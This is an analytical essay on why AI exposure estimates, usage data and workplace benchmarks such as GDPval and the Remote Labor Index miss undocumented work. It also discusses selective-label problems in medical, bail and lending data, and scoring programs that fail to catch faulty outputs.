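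Wan and colleagues then had a model sort the reasons why AI would save little time. Physical work was the most common, but real-time monitoring, live interaction, privacy and proprietary systems also made up a substantial share. The last two mostly concern closed records, which an employer could open to the model. The simulation covers only chatbots, so better tools would also help. An agent that can log in to the reservation system and send messages would already get around some of the host's problems.

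The sample requests are also limited because a second model rejects any that don't contain everything needed to answer them. This is sensible for testing what a chatbot can do with a good prompt. But it would exclude a request that faithfully reproduced the clerk's difficulty, which was that the invoice, purchase order and receipt did not contain the answer.

### What people use AI for

Another approach is to look at what people already ask AI to do. Wan and colleagues searched 4.5 million public conversations with chatbots for requests that matched O\*NET's detailed work activities. They found at least 50 suitable requests for 143 of the 2,087 activities, or 6.9 per cent. They estimate that a search costing about 300 times as much would have raised this to at most 38.6 per cent. Most activities are barely present in public chat data, though this doesn't mean they are undocumented. Many of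 the conversations came from free demonstration sites, which people doing work such as roofing have little reason to visit.

Companies that run chatbots have far more data. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) introduced "observed exposure", which combines ratings of what models could do with records of what people use Claude for. Computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts are among the most exposed, according to Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk*.

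People use AI much less than the ratings imply. The EconEvals simulation predicted a saving of at least a quarter for 7,159 tasks, but 79 per cent of them had little or no Claude use. Wan and colleagues suggest that firms need time to reorganise their work around the technology. People may also have tried AI on some of these tasks and given up because of a step that the simulation left out. The usage data can't distinguish between these explanations.

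The simulation also erred in the other direction. It had predicted little time saving for 539 of the 2,017 tasks for which people noticeably used Claude. Perhaps they wanted better work rather than faster work, or used Claude for only a small part of the task.

Usage data can also miss a step, because a program assigns each conversation to an O\*NET task. If a clerk asks Claude to draft a polite e-mail to a supplier, the conversation may count as use for handling discrepancies, even if the clerk then settles the matter by phone. Scientists' use is similarly skewed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of researchers' Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6 per cent of their time, while scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Scientists often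 gather data away from a computer.

The latest Anthropic Economic Index, from June 2026, adds a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, who estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own (Anthropic, 2026). Their estimates tended to be high in occupations with high theoretical ratings and high observed use. The estimates were above observed use and below the theoretical ratings. This may be partly because the survey reached people who use AI a lot.

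People with at least 15 years' experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers may have tacit or context-specific expertise that is hard for AI to mimic. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgement, awareness of context and reasoning about the situation. The most experienced were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

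This is the most direct evidence here that people who know a job well see more in it that AI can't do. But experienced workers may do different tasks from beginners with the same job title, or be less willing to believe that a machine could replace them. The sample was also far from typical, since about 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, against 4 per cent of US workers. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for things other than managing.

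### Employment since 2022

If exposure scores are valid, they should eventually predict changes in employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month and grouped occupations by Eloundou's scores. It found no widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three-fifths it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs.

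Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for written knowledge, the core of formal education, and complements the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. In support, they report that young workers' employment declined in occupations that involve written knowledge, and that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that involve tacit knowledge.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive, but it could also reflect how firms cut staff. Firms that expect to need fewer people usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young workers regardless of what anyone knows. The other results also have caveats. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. The researchers present the findings as descriptive facts, not as estimates of what AI caused.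 Still, ratings made in 2023 from one-line statements identify the jobs where young people have since done worse, so they are still of some use despite the missing steps.

The average score may matter less than how exposure is spread across a job. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, a 2025 study with data from 2010 to 2023, found that demand for labour fell in tasks with higher exposure, but that the loss was smaller when exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could move their effort to the others. Suppose two clerks each have ten tasks and an average exposure of 0.3. If AI can do three of the first clerk's tasks completely and none of the rest, that clerk can spend the time saved on the other seven. If AI can do 30 per cent of each of the second clerk's tasks, that clerk has no obvious task to move to. Undocumented work could be part of what workers move to.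 For example, a clerk who no longer matches invoices may have more time to phone suppliers. An exposure score would not show this, because the calls aren't on the list of tasks it is based on.

Jobs also change in response to AI, and O\*NET's lists have to catch up. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, which reported few layoffs but reduced hiring and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They have turned to "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of what the agents do. Anthropic is an unusual employer with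 a product to sell, but similar tasks probably exist elsewhere, and a 2023 list of tasks has no entry for them.

### Can a model imagine the missing steps?

The simulated workers in EconEvals came up with work that O\*NET leaves out. The programmer's task statement mentions programs, charts and diagrams, but the simulation added a half-hour conversation with a product manager and a meeting with colleagues. It could do this because many people have written about what programmers do all day. Work that goes unrecorded in one office may be described in forums, memoirs and training guides from other offices. A model trained on these could very likely guess that a clerk with a disputed invoice would phone the supplier.

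The simulation would be less accurate about how long the calls take and how often they are needed. If a simulated clerk allowed five minutes for phoning and asking instead of forty, the twelve minutes saved at the desk would be 48 per cent of the task instead of 20 per cent, and the task would count as moderately exposed even though the simulation included every step. Wan and colleagues compare their estimates with Claude usage and the older rubric, but not with timings of real workers.

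The three runs protect against one odd answer but not against an omission that appears in all three. Experts wrote much of the training text about their own jobs, so the model may leave out the same things they did. Its answers may also cover a trade's usual steps but miss local details, such as which buyer adds to orders by phone.

The simulation can go wrong even where records are plentiful. None of the programmer's eight steps is writing and running the program, although the task statement begins with writing programs and programming has some of the richest public records of any job. Wan and colleagues also report that the model tends to include steps from other tasks, so they added the filter. A filter like this might remove a real step that looks out of place, such as a bookkeeper's walk to the warehouse.

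Researchers could test this by having observers time a few hundred randomly chosen tasks and comparing their notes with simulations made beforehand. Copier repair would be a poor choice because Orr's study is famous enough that a model could draw on it to simulate technicians swapping stories. Jobs that nobody has written a book about would be better. Wan and colleagues have released the simulated workers' answers, so only the observations are still needed.

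## What models learn when part of the work is missing from the data

A language model can guess that a clerk would phone the supplier about a disputed invoice, but not what the supplier said. To see how much that can matter, suppose an accounts office flagged 1,000 invoices last year, and the clerk phoned the supplier about each one and decided correctly every time.

| | Rejected | Paid |
|---|---|---|
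| 500 high-value invoices | 300 | 200 |
| 500 low-value invoices | 100 | 400 |

A model given only the value of an invoice does best by rejecting every high-value invoice and paying every low-value one. That gets 300 + 400 = 700 right, but it rejects 200 invoices that the firm owes and pays 100 that it doesn't.

Suppose somebody turns these invoices into a benchmark and, to make the test fair, adds a sentence to each task giving the result of the phone call. A competent model could get all 1,000 right, but in the office, where nobody writes that sentence, it would still get 700. The benchmark would overstate how well the model does the clerk's job by 30 percentage points, because it supplies information that the clerk had to get by phone. Researchers try to measure this effect directly by shortening the prompts of existing tests.

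The result of the call is an unrecorded variable that settled each decision, so its absence limits how accurate a model can be. If paying is right in a share p of a group of cases that look identical in the records, the best a model can do is give the more common answer, which is right in a share max(p, 1 − p) of the group. That share is 0.6 for the high-value invoices and 0.8 for the low-value ones, or 0.7 on average.

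Another column in the data could raise this limit. Suppose 200 of the high-value invoices came from suppliers the firm had used for years, and 160 of those should have been paid, compared with 40 of the other 300. A model trained with this column would get 160 + 260 = 420 of the high-value invoices right instead of 300, and 820 overall, without any record of the calls. A model can also pass the cases with the least certain predictions to a person. If it paid the low-value invoices and left the high-value ones to the clerk, together they would get 900 right with half the phone calls.

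The firm might train the model to predict which flagged invoices lose money if paid, rather than to copy the clerk's decisions. The records would show 600 payments and no losses, because the clerk had already rejected the bad invoices. The model would learn to treat flagged invoices as safe, and a manager might conclude that the calls were a waste of time.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that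 they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

Caruana and colleagues used a dataset with 46 facts about each patient, including age, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings, but not whether the patient went to intensive care. Hospitals document intensive care in detail, but leaving it out of the dataset has the same effect on a model as never documenting it.

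An ordinary test would not have caught the problem, because researchers usually test such a model on patients held back from training. Those patients had received the same care, so the asthma rule would have improved the model's score. The rule would have become dangerous only once a hospital acted on it and sent people with asthma home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the neural networks, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network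 might recommend sending them home too. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma rule, because they could correct it by changing one number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model produces a separate graph of how each fact affects the predicted risk, so a doctor can inspect them one by one. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), but it learned the asthma rule again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause. They could delete these graphs or redraw them by hand, but only because they knew, or could find out, how doctors had treated these patients. They couldn't determine the correct risk from the data.

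### What the time of a blood test reveals

Some of the missing values in the pneumonia data were informative. The heart rate was zero for 91 per cent of patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever prepared the data had entered normal rates as zero. The model also gave a lower risk to patients without a result for a common test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors didn't usually order the test for patients who seemed healthy, so the missing results reflected doctors' impressions that the data didn't record.

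Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year, 2005–06, to predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result. The timing of a test (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the last such test) predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests they compared.

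Agniel and colleagues found that 85.4 per cent of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0 per cent of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4 per cent of those with a high one at that time. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. Most early-morning tests are also for patients staying in hospital, but this explains only some of the difference.

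The study shows that records can contain a trace of a judgement that nobody wrote down, which is encouraging for developers who can't record the judgement itself. Its models were deliberately simple and used one type of test at a time, so it doesn't show that a hospital should predict deaths from the time of a test. The trace also depends on doctors continuing to make that judgement. If the hospital let software order the tests, or began testing every patient at 4 am, the hour would no longer indicate that a doctor was worried. A model that relied on the hour would then predict less accurately, even though its score on old records had made it look able to replace the doctor.

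Later researchers have found the same problem elsewhere. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that came at least partly from staff testing the sicker patients more often. Researchers had first attributed it to the body clock. Some studies now try to measure the effect of testing patterns. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, for example, includes control analyses of how much these patterns contribute to its predictions.

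### Outcomes that nobody sees

The hospitals could at least find out which patients had died. In other work, the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant would come back only if the judge releases them on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem. The released defendants are not a random sample, because judges chose them, perhaps partly for reasons that were never recorded. A model that looks accurate on released defendants may therefore be wrong about the rest.

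*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), by the same five researchers, also describes an algorithm trained to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concludes that judges seem to respond to "noise" as if it were signal. An unrecorded variable is therefore worth recovering only if it improved the decisions. The invoice arithmetic assumed that the clerk's calls always led to the right answer. If the clerk trusted anyone with a pleasant voice, the calls would make the decisions worse, and a model with no information about them might do better than the clerk.

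D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem while advising a company that made small loans. If the AI system would have refused someone the loan officers had approved, the company could check the system's judgment, because it knew whether that person had repaid. If the system would have approved someone the officers had refused, the company had no repayment record to check, because it had never made the loan.

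D'Amour's article is a commentary on a 2025 paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who worked out what such records can still show. Suppose a lender decides at random which applications an officer will assess with AI advice and which without. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would default. So if fewer defaulters got loans in one group, the officers there must have refused more of them, and the lender can compare the two groups' decisions without knowing who the refused defaulters were. But an AI system that nobody has yet allowed to decide alone can only be placed within a range. If there is only one group of human decisions to compare it with, the width of the range is

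(1 + c) × s

where s is the share of cases that people refused and the AI would approve, and c is the cost of a wrong refusal relative to a wrong approval.

Suppose the firm in the 1,000-invoice example eventually learns whether each invoice it paid was correct but never learns about those it refused. The clerk paid 600, all of them correct, and the model would refuse 200 of these, so it makes 200 known errors. The clerk and the model both refuse another 300, so they make the same errors on those. The remaining 100 are low-value invoices that the clerk refused and the model would pay. If these are all bad, the model makes 300 more errors than the clerk. If they are all good, the clerk has made 100 errors, and the difference is only 100. The range is 200 errors wide, which agrees with the formula for s = 0.1 and equal costs. The firm can't calculate the model's exact accuracy, but it can tell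 that the clerk makes fewer errors.

The range narrows if two groups of officers follow different policies. The more lenient group approves some applicants whom the stricter one would refuse, and the lender then sees whether those applicants repay.

To get an exact figure, researchers often fill in the missing outcomes from similar cases. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes this as common practice and notes that several computer-science methods assume that past decisions depended only on recorded facts. The invoices show what can go wrong. Every high-value invoice that the clerk paid was correct, so filling in the refused ones from these would make all 300 look correct. The same would happen to the low-value invoices. The clerk would appear to have made 400 mistakes, and a model that paid everything would score 100 per cent.

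The difficulty remains in recent work. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results only by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, approval was unrelated to how the case would turn out. If the decision-maker knew more than the record contains, as a clerk who phones suppliers does, it gives ranges instead.

### Judgement that is in the text but not in the criteria

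With the patients, defendants and invoices, the model lacked facts about the case itself. Sometimes the model sees everything the expert saw and lacks only the expert's reasons. The October 2026 Stanford study by Spangher and colleagues examines this second situation. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts. The researchers sort the judgements into decisions by gatekeepers (an editor accepts a paper), selections by experts (a jury awards a prize) and votes by a community (readers upvote a story).

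They compared programs, programs plus written criteria, and a full model trained directly on the texts and verdicts. A program might check whether a code change makes failing tests pass. A language model applies the criteria, one of which might be whether a story can be read aloud without stumbling. The full model's training usually included the criteria scores. The table gives the AUC of each on six of the 42 tasks. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and the last column gives the lead of programs plus criteria over guessing as a share of the full model's lead. For stories this is (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57 per cent.

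| What the model predicts | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers on a mathematics forum | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Public comments that got a reply from a US agency | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Most-read BBC news stories | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
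| Upvotes for short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

The researchers used four automated methods to find criteria, but they may still have missed some. One method shows a language model some texts with their verdicts, asks for criteria that would predict the verdicts, and repeats this with the examples it got wrong. To estimate how much further searching would add, the researchers used a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If the last round of searching improved the AUC by G, and a share μ of its proposals were new, the estimated remaining improvement is G × μ / (1 − μ), assuming each further round adds μ times as much as the one before. For example, if the last round added 0.006 and a quarter of its proposals were new, about 0.002 would remain. For short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the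 researchers estimate that it would level off at 0.668, far below the full model's 0.792.

The estimate assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria early. It also covers only ten tasks, and the researchers mark five, including citations and most-read news, as cases where more searching could narrow the gap. No expert wrote criteria for the study, although some came from a collection of human-written guidance. An experienced magazine editor might do better, but the surgeons left out steps while teaching, which suggests that the editor would miss things too.

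The full model could also be ahead because it learned signals unrelated to quality, such as that stories posted at a certain hour get more votes. The researchers listed 22 to 70 such signals for each of 13 tasks and removed everything these could explain from the full model's scores. After that, it still beat the written criteria on only three tasks, and on one of those the lead was within the margin of error. The other two were upvotes for stories and citations of papers.

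Spangher and colleagues consider this test too strict because it also removes real quality. A longer story may also be better. They therefore treat the other ten results as uninformative. That is reasonable, but it leaves short stories as the best evidence for the gap, since citations are also among the tasks where more criteria might help.

### Can a rubric explain a joke?

The study's statements about humour seem to conflict. Its introduction lists humour with fiction and peer review as fields where only 61 to 85 per cent of the shared preference can be put into words, and then calls humour "highly articulable". The detailed results support the second description, since written criteria reach about 85 per cent for joke upvotes, the top of that range. One of the strongest criteria is misdirection followed by a reveal. Programs, however, capture only about a third of what the written criteria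 do for humour, the lowest share of any field.

Some of this success may be due to the language model that applies the criteria. The strongest criterion for jokes was how likely a joke is to spread. To apply it, a grader must already know what people like to share, and Spangher and colleagues think that language models probably learned this from their training text. The written criterion therefore leaves out much of the knowledge needed to apply it. Duguid similarly objects that a codebook is useless to someone who can't already read it.

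Written criteria explained experts' selections best and community votes worst. For research papers the differences were small: 64 per cent for prizes, 61 for acceptance and 58 for citations. The gap tended to widen as more people judged, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but the researchers say the study does not explicitly test this idea. They have only ruled out other explanations, so they write of a "gap" and not of tacit knowledge.

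Two people also read texts that scored high under the full model but not under the written criteria. They most often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name, but a grader can't tell from a rubric item like "a surprising ending" which endings surprise people.

### What happens when developers reward the written part

Developers increasingly train models against rubrics and checking programs, so it matters whether this training drives out qualities that nobody has written down. Spangher and colleagues first looked at sets of human work that people had chosen from, such as several answers to one question. The full model agreed with people's choices more often than the written criteria did in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two disagreed about which paper was the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. When they disagreed about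 which mathematics answer was accepted, it was right only 1.4 times as often.

Three language models then wrote answers to the same prompts in several styles, and both predictors ranked these answers together with human ones. The full model's top-ranked answer was on average at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked answer was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. So choosing by the full model lost less on the criteria than choosing by the criteria lost on the full model. For one prompt, about a necromancer, choosing by the criteria gave a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and scored full marks for escalation and payoff. Choosing by the full model gave a quiet first-person account with no dialogue.

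Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The comparison is plausible, but a ten-point difference between two rankings is modest. No people judged the machine-written answers, and the researchers did not train a model on either predictor. A developer who trains against a rubric for months would optimize for the criteria much harder than someone choosing the best of about twenty answers, so the loss could be larger in practice. It could also be smaller if the developer mixes rubrics with people's preferences.

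The researchers suggest leaving some tasks with very large gaps to people and speculate that AI may never surpass humans in fields such as creative writing. Their results don't show this, because the gap is between two kinds of AI model. The better model learned from recorded verdicts, which is a reason to collect more of them.

One task in the study was to predict from the text which web novels would go on to Amazon's Kindle Unlimited service, and programs and criteria reached only 0.566. The researchers included it partly because such decisions depend on information outside the text, which verdicts can't supply.

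### How much the text already holds

Liu and colleagues think models learn much that nobody has documented. They point out that training data contains e-mail threads, drafts, meeting notes and the history of code changes as well as finished documents. People reason in the unfinished material without meaning to teach anybody, and a model trained on enough of it picks up the reasoning. Liu and colleagues think most of what makes models useful comes from such patterns, not from facts that somebody set out to record. They cite research suggesting that language models can monitor their own uncertainty and change strategy when stuck, which the models presumably learned without written instructions.

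This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the Stanford results give it some support. The language models could judge whether a joke would spread and apply criteria as loose as whether a story's tension keeps the reader turning pages. Spangher and colleagues also point out that understanding a vague request takes some tacit knowledge. Their full model seems to have learned more than the particular texts it had seen. On five tasks with enough recent texts, its lead was no larger for texts old enough to have been in its original training data than for later ones.

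A language model would probably also reject the asthma rule. The models of the 1990s learned about asthma only from a column in a table, but today's models are trained on a great deal of medical writing that describes it as a danger. That general knowledge can correct for a misleading dataset, at least where people have written about the subject, but it would help less with a pattern peculiar to one hospital.

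Shaw is more pessimistic and writes that tacit knowledge "casts only scant shadows into the digital record". Several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture used AI to work out a program's design from its code. According to Shaw, they mostly recovered the parts and how these fit together, but mostly failed to recover the ideas behind the design. This is a serious objection because software is among the best-documented kinds of work. But these systems started from the code, and a model that could also read the designers' e-mails might recover more of their reasons.

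Liu and colleagues argue that a coding assistant learns from clumsy workarounds as well as elegant solutions, and that training on text gives it no way to tell them apart. A model trained on accounts work could likewise pick up bad habits from offices that paid whatever the supplier claimed. Data on outcomes would help correct this, but, as with bail, an office has outcomes only for the cases it approved.

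How much the text helps also depends on what is missing. A model may learn from writing about late payments and bad excuses that a supplier who can't name the person who placed an order is suspicious. That knowledge would help if the firm transcribed its calls, as some call centres do, or let the model phone or e-mail the supplier. But if the model sees only the value of each invoice, it has no supplier's excuses to assess, and it will still get 700 out of 1,000.

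## Audits of what workplace benchmarks cover and check

The invoice benchmark that supplies the results of the clerk's phone calls is imaginary, but real benchmarks also differ from the work they represent. In 2026, researchers began to measure the differences. One team matched thousands of benchmark tasks with the jobs people do. Another read the programs that score such tasks and identified which mistakes they would miss.

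### Which work the tasks come from

For *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They chose benchmarks where an AI agent works through several steps, for example in a web browser, and where at least some tasks resemble real work.

The researchers built two lists from O\*NET to match the benchmark tasks against. One has 23 job families, such as management and legal occupations, broken down into occupations and their tasks. The other has 41 activities, such as "getting information", under four headings: information input, interacting with others, mental processes and work output. GPT-5 matched each benchmark task to every entry it involved. For benchmarks with many similar tasks, the researchers took a few at a time and stopped when more added little. This left 10,288 tasks.

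GPT-5 found a job family for 91.2 per cent of these tasks and an activity for 95.5 per cent. People who checked 90 of its matches by hand agreed with about nine in ten. Most disagreements were over vague tasks such as "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing. The method has some independent support, since OpenAI counted 26 of the 41 activities in GDPval's open tasks and Wang and colleagues' figure works out at 24.

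The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing, which employs 7.6 per cent of American workers. Management accounted for only 1.4 per cent of the 19,179 matches, architecture and engineering for 0.7 per cent, and law for 0.3 per cent, or fewer than 60 matches. There are more matches than tasks, presumably because one task can fit several fields. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* puts total US pay at about $1,326 billion a year for management and $564 billion for computing.

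Coverage of work activities was just as uneven. Benchmarks mostly test getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1 and 2.4 per cent of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They hardly test interacting with others, which most jobs require. Together the 43 benchmarks cover 35 of the 41 activities, but an activity counts as covered if even one task matches it.

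The exact shares depend on how tasks were sampled and counted. A benchmark of 12,251 online shopping tasks contributed 300 tasks to the sample, as did a benchmark of 340 tasks. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, contributed only its few public examples. Still, law seems unlikely to have a large share under any method of counting.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience". Builders prefer fields where they can state a task in a few sentences and have a program check the answer. A code change passes its tests or fails them, but it may take a year to find out whether a manager was right to postpone a project. The researchers didn't ask benchmark builders about their reasons, and other explanations are possible, such as AI researchers knowing programming better than law. If convenience is the main reason, benchmarks will lean towards well-documented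 work even if nobody intends it, because people usually already write down the tasks that are easy to state and check.

### Why "digital" work may still leave no record

Wang and colleagues regard management as a missed opportunity because 88 per cent of it is digital. The figure is 71 per cent for architecture and engineering and 70 per cent for law. They got these figures by having a model label each O\*NET task "digital" or "physical". With only those two labels available, a negotiation or a staff meeting would probably be labelled "digital".

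The chief executives in Porter and Nohria's time-use study spent most of their working time face to face with other people. They are unusual managers, and the 88 per cent is a share of tasks rather than hours, but it can hardly mean that managers do nearly all their work on a computer. Benchmarks may neglect management partly because much of it happens in conversation, which produces no files that a benchmark builder could put in a task.

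The comparison with O\*NET also hides some gaps. A test of invoice matching counts as covering a bookkeeper's task of reconciling discrepancies, but O\*NET's description doesn't mention phoning the supplier, so the audit can't detect that the test leaves out the call too. Wang and colleagues recognize a version of this problem, noting that a task can be relevant to a job without being representative of it and that many benchmarks simplify the work. They found that 27 per cent of tasks needed only one activity.

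### How GDPval's rules shape its tasks

None of the 43 benchmarks covers more job families or activities than OpenAI's GDPval. OpenAI has published the rules it used to build GDPval. Each rule was reasonable, but most excluded some undocumented work.

Workers in the 44 occupations that OpenAI chose together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI required at least 60 per cent of an occupation's tasks to be digital, which makes sense for a test in which the answer is a file. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes this threshold as a starting point, meant to focus on occupations where AI could have the most effect.

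The same announcement describes the rule as counting tasks that don't involve physical work or manual labour, so talking counts. The list of occupations includes concierges, social workers, private detectives and police supervisors, as well as accountants and lawyers. GDPval can test such jobs only through the documents they produce, so a task could be based on a social worker's report on a family but not on the visit itself.

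OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied to write tasks for GDPval, and those it accepted had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. This was expensive but probably worth it, because Wang and colleagues found that many automatically generated benchmarks captured only simplified fragments of real work. Experts gave the tasks in GDPval's open set an average of 4.5 out of 5 for how representative they were. But they rated the tasks one at a time, and a set of typical tasks can still leave out a large part of a job.

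GDPval's open set has only five tasks for each occupation. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, it involves 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O\*NET lists for these occupations, or 14 per cent. The full set of 1,320 tasks very likely covers more, and some of the 1,470 are physical tasks that GDPval was not meant to include.

At least three people reviewed every task. The most important rule for undocumented work was that one of them, from the same occupation, had to confirm that another professional could complete the task with the material provided. This keeps the comparison fair, because if the person who wrote the task knew something that the model had not been told, the graders would be comparing what the two knew instead of how well they worked.

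Suppose an accountant submitted the air-filter case to GDPval with only the invoice, the purchase order and the log. The reviewer would object that these weren't enough to settle it. The accountant would then add a note saying that the buyer had ordered 20 more filters by phone and that the warehouse had found them. Another accountant could now complete the task, but it would no longer include the clerk's forty minutes of phoning and searching. GDPval's builders ran a small experiment with shortened prompts to see how much full briefings help models.

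They also excluded five kinds of work outright. They don't explain each exclusion, but the reasons are not hard to guess.

| Excluded | Likely reason | What the clerk's case would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | The model submits files | The walk to the shelves |
| Communication between people | A human partner might answer each model differently | The call to the supplier |
| Tasks needing extensive tacit knowledge | Other professionals might not be able to do or grade the task from the prompt | The sense that the supplier is honest |
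| Proprietary software | Other researchers couldn't rerun the test without a licence | The firm's accounting system |
| Personal data | Privacy | Any customer's details on file |

OpenAI conceded in its GDPval announcement that most jobs involve more than anyone could put in a list of tasks. It gave the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write. GDPval starts after that conversation, with a request for the brief.

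### Buying finished work from freelancers

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects for *Remote Labor Index* instead of writing most of the tasks themselves. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork, paid $41 on average for each sample, and collected 550 projects. After several rounds of review, and with some examples from elsewhere, they had 240. These include architectural drawings, product designs, games, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

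Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Mazeika and colleagues dropped 21 of Upwork's 64 categories of work because the work was physical (local photography), took a long time to show results (getting a website to rank higher in searches) or was hard to display to judges (back-end programming). Not every exclusion makes the models look better, since they are good at programming. Within the remaining categories, the researchers removed projects that required interaction with other people.

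The freelancer who had done each job supplied its brief and files, which were meant to contain enough information to complete the project. When something was missing or unclear, the researchers asked the freelancer, who by then knew how the job had turned out and anything the client had explained along the way. The brief may therefore be clearer than the one the freelancer first received.

Freelance work is probably better documented than most office work, because a client who hires a stranger has to describe what they want, whereas a manager can ask a long-standing employee to "do the usual for the Henderson account". A benchmark built from freelance projects will therefore contain few tasks that rely on this kind of unwritten knowledge.

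The scoring, though, leaves more room for unstated judgement than most benchmarks do. The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but this often wasn't enough, particularly for design, because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to having judges compare the two pieces of work as a whole, and the judges agreed more than 94 per cent of the time.

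### What the scoring programs check

A benchmark can represent a job well and still check only part of what the job should produce. Hua and colleagues propose that every workplace benchmark come with a one-page record of four things. The table fills in their record for a programming task they examined and for the invoice test by Zhu and colleagues.

| Field | What it records | File-upload task | Invoice test |
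|---|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work | Following a procedure; record-keeping | Inspection; record-keeping |
| Tested setting | Materials, tools, role and starting point | A file of users, login details and a simulated storage service | Six invoices with their purchase orders and receipts |
| Required work product | What the next person needs | A working script, and a stored copy of the user file | Correct postings and a list of discrepancies |
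| Evaluated result | What the score depends on | The script runs and puts a non-empty file of the right format in the right place | The right invoices posted and the right discrepancies found |

The file-upload task comes from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering work. The task's instructions require the agent to upload a particular file of users, but none of its six tests compares the uploaded rows with that file. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts to demonstrate this. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every e-mail address. All three passed all six tests. Adding one line that compared the rows made all three fail, while the correct script still passed.

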